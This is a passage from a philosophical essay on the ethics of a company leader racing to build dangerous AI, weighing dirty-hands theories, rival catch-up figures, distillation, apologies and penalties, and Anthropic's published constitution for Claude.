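Whether racing was the leader's least bad choice then depends on what else she could have tried. She could have offered to hold back if the others did, with some way of checking compliance, and raced only if they refused. If they had refused, she would have been roughly where she is now, perhaps a few weeks behind. If they had accepted, the danger would have fallen to 5%. Racing without making the offer was therefore not her least bad choice, unless the offer was hopeless or the delay very harmful.

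If each of the three companies believes it is more careful than the other two, at least two are wrong, including the most reckless one. The invented leader is careful by stipulation, but a real company head who finds the worse-hands argument convincing should ask whether her competitors find it convincing too, with her company as the worse hands.

### How closely the rivals follow

The hope of getting there first looks weaker if rivals are never far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was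 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

When Kimi's weights came out a month earlier, the gap had been 64 days. Several earlier open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

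In cybersecurity, where a dangerous model could do a lot of damage, the gap seems to be wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. They also report that the leading companies were close on Epoch's general index in October, when the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's scored 166.

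These figures support one half of the leader's argument and weaken the other. If she stayed out, others would apparently build much the same thing within months, so her absence wouldn't prevent it. But by racing she keeps any given level of ability out of worse hands for only a few months. That might be enough time to fix the software a new model could attack, though it seems a short time to make her rivals' systems two-thirds less dangerous.

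Her own models may also help her rivals keep up through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A team that does this pays for an expensive answer once and can keep using it.

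Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for computing power. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

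If it matters even moderately, the leader can't treat the danger from her rivals as independent of her. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If she stayed out, one fewer company would be making breakthroughs, so such developers would presumably move more slowly, and the danger might be less than 12%. But if they had several other strong models to learn from, her absence might hardly slow them.

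### The best case for racing

The most convincing argument for racing is based on how many rivals the leader has, and it holds even if she doesn't win. One of two players can reassure the other by holding back, but if one of ten drops out, the other nine may barely react. A company also can't sign treaties or impose sanctions as a government can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that even governments may find it hard to avoid a race without international cooperation.

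In setting out their opponents' case, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why safety research may depend on frontier AI. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems might also do some of the research themselves. A company at the frontier could then find out how to make such systems safer and publish the methods. This is the most likely way for the leader to reduce the danger from her rivals as much as she claims. It helps that they are close behind, because companies that can copy a rival's abilities in three months might copy its safety methods as quickly, if they want to.

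Rivals might not want to use safety methods that are expensive or slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research is useful only to developers who are able to stop. Learning that a system is dangerous does little good if competition forces the company to release it anyway. This is a serious problem for the leader, because racing means going at least as fast as her rivals. If she stopped when her tests came out badly, she would fall behind unless they stopped too. The argument from safety research is therefore a much better reason to be near the frontier than to keep up no matter what.

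For a real company, then, the evidence makes it fairly easy to believe that staying out would change little, but harder to believe that racing reduces the danger from other companies by more than the danger it adds. Staying out could change little even if racing adds at least as much danger as it removes. In that case the worse-hands argument fails, even though some other companies would handle AI worse.

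### If she helped to start the race

In the example so far, the race was already under way before the leader joined it. In the variation used to explain Cullity's view, her early products frightened her rivals into hurrying, which raised the danger from 8% to 12%. Her present choice still saves 160 million expected lives by lowering the danger to 10%. But that is two points higher than when she began, so her conduct as a whole has added 160 million expected deaths.

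Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, thought that people can be forced to do wrong only if they have already done something wrong. The twentieth-century philosopher Alan Donagan used this idea to defend the consistency of morality. If a man knowingly promises the same evening to two people, he will break a promise whatever he does. Donagan thought the man broke the rules of morality when he made the second promise, and would never have been trapped if he had followed them, so his situation doesn't show that the rules conflict.

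Aquinas also thought that people can often escape such traps. A man who gives to the poor out of vanity does wrong, and he also does wrong if he gives them nothing when he ought to give. But he can stop being vain and give for a better reason. The leader can't escape in this way, because her rivals will still be in a hurry even if she gives up her ambition.

Donagan's distinction lets an opponent of dirty hands admit that some people can't avoid wrongdoing, while denying that this happens to anyone who has behaved well. But the logical arguments against dilemmas apply however a person got into one. If the leader can't, without contradiction, be under two final requirements that she can't meet together, neither can the man who made two conflicting promises. A more careful version would say that he now ought to keep the more important promise, and that his wrongdoing was making both.

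On that version, the leader is right to race now but was wrong to launch her early products, and anything she owes stems from the launch. Nielsen could agree, provided the launch was wrong at the time. If nobody could have foreseen how her rivals would react, she was unlucky, not at fault, and is in the same position as someone who found the race already under way.

### Spattered hands

Much of what is bad about the leader's situation also results from other people's choices, so Rubenstein's term "spattered hands" might describe her better than "dirty hands" does. The aid agencies Rubenstein discusses face a hard choice too. If they leave a refugee camp to stop armed groups from exploiting their help, they abandon people who are suffering.

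The description fits distillation fairly well. The leader sells access to her models for ordinary purposes, and a rival uses their outputs to train a less safe model. She didn't intend this and may have forbidden it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, restrict distillation in their terms. But she keeps selling access even though she can foresee this use.

Rowe (2016), in *Providing aid and foreseeing harm*, denies that aid workers share responsibility for what others do with their help. He compares aid that leads to the deaths of twenty people with a rescue at a bridge that also leads to harm. He argues that the rescuer isn't to blame for that harm, and that the aid workers aren't to blame either because the two cases have the same structure. If Rowe is right, the leader might not share responsibility for her rivals' four points, even if her models helped to produce them. But she is less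 obviously a rescuer than an aid worker is, because her customers pay her and most of them were in no danger.

Neither Rubenstein's idea nor Rowe's objection to it covers the other six points. In the refugee camp, somebody else picks up the weapon, but if one of the leader's own systems causes the catastrophe, no rival has to do anything further for people to die. Her rivals gave her a reason to build it, but that doesn't make the danger theirs. Similarly, if a factory owner dumps waste in a river because his competitors do and he would otherwise go bankrupt, the people downstream are still drinking his waste, even though his competitors are partly to blame for the pressure on him.

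## What each view asks of the leader

Suppose the leader is right that racing is the least bad choice and that 10% is the lowest risk she can reach, and her rivals have turned down her offer to hold back together. Before her company trains its next system, she writes an open letter to the people it will endanger. Nielsen, Williams, Stocker, Gowans and Eggert could all agree that she should race, but each would have her write a different letter.

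### Five letters

The leader's statement would be shortest on Nielsen's view. She would say that building a machine that may kill everyone is normally monstrous, that in these circumstances it leaves less evil in the world than anything else she could do, and that she is sorry the world is in this position. She wouldn't apologise. Nielsen might even find an apology slightly dishonest, as though she were disowning her own decision. If she felt guilty anyway, he would understand, but he wouldn't want her to present the feeling as evidence that she had done wrong.

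It is harder to say what Williams would have her admit. Walzer notes that Williams once said that "many people can recognize" the thought that the best course can involve doing something wrong, without quite saying that he shared it. Williams was surer about the feeling, and in a passage that Eggert quotes, he writes that someone in such a conflict will have reason for "regret at the deepest level" whatever she does. In a letter written in his spirit, which he would want her to find hard to write, she would concede that her readers may justly complain and wouldn't cite the two percentage points to argue them out of it.

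Stocker would want her to say that racing is both justified and wrong. De Wijze (2012), in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’*, borrows his description of acts that are "justified, even obligatory, but none the less wrong and shameful". So she should feel shame as well as sorrow, and her letter should describe the danger she creates as plainly as the danger she prevents. But she can learn little from this judgment about what to do next, and her letter could describe racing completely and honestly without saying what she will do.

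Gowans, who rejects conflicting verdicts, would have her write that she is doing what she ought to do and, by doing it, failing in a responsibility to her readers. It matters to him that the letter is addressed to them, because a press release about the risks with the same facts wouldn't treat each reader as someone she has to answer to. Since his theory works best where people already know each other, he could most easily explain why she owes such a letter to her own staff.

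Eggert asks for the most action. She thinks remorse can be appropriate after a permissible wrong, and that the agent may have to apologise and "make efforts to otherwise address the wrong done". She also wants people to change the conditions that force such choices on them, so after writing her letter the leader should presumably press governments for an agreement that would let every company slow down, even if she lost the lead as a result. Eggert takes no position on whether people with dirty hands deserve blame. The leader could therefore write "I have wronged you" and let her readers decide whether to blame her.

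### Where the letters lead to the same conduct

All five would require the leader to keep the risk as low as she can, because a lesser-evil justification covers only the least bad option. If she could cut the risk from 10% to 9.5% by delaying a release for a month and didn't, she would be adding 40 million expected deaths without justification. Nielsen would condemn this as strongly as anyone. All five would also agree on several other things she should do, though not always for the same reasons.

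| What she does | Nielsen's reason | What a moral remainder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the risk as low as she can | A higher risk is not the lesser evil | Very little |
| Stops racing if her rivals agree to stop | Racing no longer prevents anything worse | A reason to work for that agreement as a form of repair |
| Publishes what her safety tests show | Governments and other companies can act on it | People at risk may be owed the truth even if they can't act on it |
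| Apologises | Apologising may do some good | She has wronged people, so she owes it even if it does no good |

The last two rows matter when candour is no longer useful. Suppose the governments that could influence the race already know everything in the letter, and the only people who haven't heard are farmers in a country with no AI industry. The leader has a reason to write to the farmers if she wrongs them by racing, but not if she judges only by results.

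But the high stakes also limit what she can owe them. Suppose that explaining herself in every language would cost $10 million, and that the same money would pay for tests that lower the danger by a hundredth of a percentage point, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. The farmers themselves would surely want her to pay for the tests, so the duty to explain can be outweighed too. In practice, a remainder mostly gives her duties that take nothing away from safety, such as answering questions truthfully and not congratulating herself.

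### Paying before the harm

The hiker could wait until the storm was over and then pay for the window. The leader can't plan on doing that, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate, and if none happens, she will find it easy to conclude that she owes nothing. A leader who waits until the race is over will probably never compensate anyone, so before it ends she has to give people whatever she owes them for putting them at risk.

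The leader can't compensate people with money for the risk she imposes on them. If a life is valued at $1 million, a 6% chance of death from her own systems comes to $60,000 a person, or $480 trillion for 8 billion people. It's also unclear whether they have lost anything she could put a price on, since racing lowers their total risk. Insurance might cover smaller disasters, but it would be no use after the one she fears most, because there would be no survivors to compensate.

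The leader can explain and apologise early, while she is still racing and means to continue. An apology normally includes a resolution to stop, but people often apologise for things they intend to keep doing. A family renovating their house, for example, puts a note through the neighbours' doors to apologise for the noise. To be more than a courtesy, the note must also give the working hours, a phone number and the date the builders will finish. The leader would similarly need to say in her letter what test results would make her stop, who outside the company can hold her to that, and what would end the race.

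If the race ends safely, the leader may think the result clears her of wrongdoing. Walzer considers a politician who anxiously awaits history's verdict and gets a favourable one. The politician will be relieved, but Walzer sees no reason why he should now think himself justified if he knows that what he did was wrong. Perhaps his victims will absolve him when they see how well things turned out, "but history has no powers of absolution". After a safe race, everyone the leader endangered could forgive her, but she couldn't absolve herself by pointing out that nothing happened.

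### Guilt and the price of it

Walzer thinks guilt shows what kind of politician someone is. A man who was only moral would have kept his hands clean, and one who was only a politician "would pretend that they were clean". The moral politician knows he crossed a limit and admits it. Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* describes this as the standard view, on which suffering is the appropriate response of a responsible politician.

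But anyone can claim to be suffering. Walzer raises this problem with Max Weber's ideal politician, who does terrible things with a heavy heart and gives up his soul by doing them. Walzer calls this figure a "suffering servant" and says we tend to suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". A company head invites the same suspicion if she tells interviewers how badly she sleeps while her shares rise in value.

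So Walzer wants other people to help set the leader's penalty. He is drawn to Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept their own execution, though he thinks the play exaggerates a sensible idea. Someone who breaks a law in protest may accept the penalty to show that she takes the law seriously, and a politician who breaks a moral rule could do something similar. But usually nobody is in a position to punish the politician, and Walzer can't think of any suitable authority except a priest.

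One of his footnotes contains a milder precedent. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might stay away from communion for three years. The leader could accept something comparable, such as leaving her post when the race ends or giving up what she earned from it. That wouldn't do much for the people she endangered, but she would bear some consequence for her guilt.

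Tamar Meisels and Neil Levy both oppose punishment. De Wijze reports that Meisels thinks punishing someone who acted carefully and in good faith means punishing the innocent, and that this is "simply wrong", not a paradox. Levy argues that a person deserves blame only if she could have avoided doing wrong, and someone who does wrong whatever she chooses could not. He also asks how a punishment could express the honour that Walzer wants to show the same person. He would rather society acknowledged what happened and compensated the victims, on behalf of everyone who shares responsibility for it.

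De Wijze agrees that the usual reasons for punishing people don't fit these cases, but offers three others. Punishment may let the guilty person atone and rejoin the community, it may acknowledge the evil that the victims suffered, and it may mark the fact that she helped to cause something terrible, even if she isn't to blame. Atonement mostly benefits the leader, who could do penance without anyone punishing her. Acknowledging the victims matters more, though a public inquiry might do it as well as a penalty would. The third reason is subject to the timing problem, because if nothing terrible happens she has caused nothing terrible, and if everyone dies there will be no court to punish her.

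Levy's alternative doesn't quite fit the leader either. De Wijze complains that it is vague, and asks whether compensating a tortured terrorist would mean freeing him, apologising to him or paying him. Since nobody voted for the leader, her company also can't expect the public to share what it owes, as voters might share what a politician owes.

Levy's worry that a penalty would deter people from acting rightly is more important in the invented leader's case. But Walzer points out that politicians also commit crimes that they only *think* they ought to commit, and he doesn't want them to do so too quickly or too often. Both worries apply to AI. A penalty might make a mistaken leader hesitate, or it might drive out a careful one and leave the race to people who don't mind being punished. Taking away the profits would avoid much of this difficulty. The invented leader would race even if nobody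 made any money, so losing her profits wouldn't stop her, but it might well stop someone who was using the worse-hands argument to get rich.

A penalty of this kind may also avoid a puzzle at the end of Walzer's essay. He says that we can't make a guilty politician bear a penalty without dirtying our own hands, and that we must then find a way to bear one too. De Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, worries that this leads to an endless series of punishers who all need punishing. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, but he thinks punishing someone dirties the punisher's hands only above some threshold of seriousness. Making a rich person give back her profits is presumably below it.

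### Moral cover

Critics fear that talk of necessary wrongs makes wrongdoing easier. De Wijze concedes that if dirty hands are impossible, defending the idea is a harmful mistake, because people "can and will" use it as "moral cover" for evil acts that they call necessary and honourable. He takes this as a reason to show that the idea is coherent, but people can misuse a coherent idea too. A company head might say that she knows racing is wrong and bears the burden of it, win admiration for her honesty, and keep racing as before.

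Nielsen's view can also give a leader an excuse, because once she has persuaded herself that racing is the lesser evil, she has nothing to answer for. On either view, the danger is in calling something necessary when it isn't. The view that something wrong remains at least gives people a reason to keep questioning her afterwards.

Psychologists have studied a related effect called moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing something good. In a 2001 experiment, participants who had been given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring task. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that it shrank to 0.15 when many laboratories repeated the experiment.

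A more recent meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The licensing effect averaged 0.65 standard deviations when other people observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the figures to 0.51 and roughly zero. The meta-analysis concludes that licensing is mainly about reputation, because someone who has shown other people that she is good can then behave a little worse without losing her good name.

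The result for observed participants comes from only 11 measurements of the effect, on 546 people, and the observers were strangers. The experiments tested things like donations to charity and choices between imaginary job candidates. Although a company head also does her good deeds in public, we can learn very little from these experiments about someone who spends years running a company, with a board and lawyers to advise her.

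They also start with a good deed, whereas a leader who says that racing wrongs people is admitting to a bad one. Ferguson and colleagues studied the effects of bad deeds separately, using 132 results from 14,443 people. Participants who had done, recalled or imagined something bad later behaved somewhat better than others, by 0.27 standard deviations, but only in studies that measured good behaviour. They found no reliable sign that one bad act led to another. If this carried over to company heads, a leader who thought she had done wrong might be slightly safer than one who was proud of her choice. But her audience might treat the confession itself as a good deed, in which case the licensing experiments would be the better comparison. We can't tell from either set of experiments which would happen.

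### Anthropic's apology

We can apply the five views to the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. In a passage about Claude's wellbeing, Askell and Carlsmith write for the company that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They defend the bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." They acknowledge that building Claude under these conditions could have serious costs for Claude. If Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) and bears such costs, they write, "to whatever extent we are contributing unnecessarily to those costs, we apologize".

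So the company accepts responsibility and apologises while defending its decision to build. Its acceptance of responsibility presumably covers everyone, but it apologises only to Claude, even though the passage says that competition and lack of time also affect the company's efforts to do right by "the rest of the world".

The apology also covers only *unnecessary* costs. Nielsen could endorse it, because unnecessary harm is no part of the lesser evil. He would probably take "full responsibility" to mean that others may blame the company if it has miscalculated. Gowans and Eggert would look for an apology for the costs that the company couldn't avoid, which the wording leaves out.

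Williams might be more generous, because the word "regardless" shows that the company isn't using its rivals as an excuse, and the company tries to consider the costs from Claude's side. Stocker would find only part of what he wanted, since in this passage the company criticises the conditions it works in but doesn't call its own conduct wrong or shameful. Near the end of the document, Askell and Carlsmith ask, "What do Claude and Anthropic owe each other?" and say they can't answer definitively yet. Gowans would think this was the right question and would want the company to ask it about the public too.

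Eggert would also want to know what the company has done. It has promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them and to preserve the weights of released models, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It has also given some models the ability to end conversations with abusive users. These look like attempts to make up for a possible wrong before anyone knows whether there is a victim, which is roughly what the timing problem requires of the leader.

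Apologies that begin with "if" are often evasive, because the speaker could easily find out whether she had hurt anyone. This one is more defensible, since nobody knows whether Claude has interests. Human beings clearly do, so an apology to the people whom AI endangers would need fewer conditions.

The passage has done little to protect the company from criticism. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* reports that one of the two main objections to the document is that it doesn't go far enough. According to the paper, people who make this objection ask how Anthropic can justify its actions overall given everything it says in the document, so they are treating the company's admissions as evidence against it.

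Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's concern for Claude's wellbeing an unusual stance for a technology company to take publicly. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the world to accept scams and hacks, which are a more familiar kind of harm. The victims are people, many of whom a company could find and help. Altman argues that AI's benefits are far larger, and Nielsen could accept that defence if the claim is true. Eggert would still ask what the company intends to do for the people who lose their savings.
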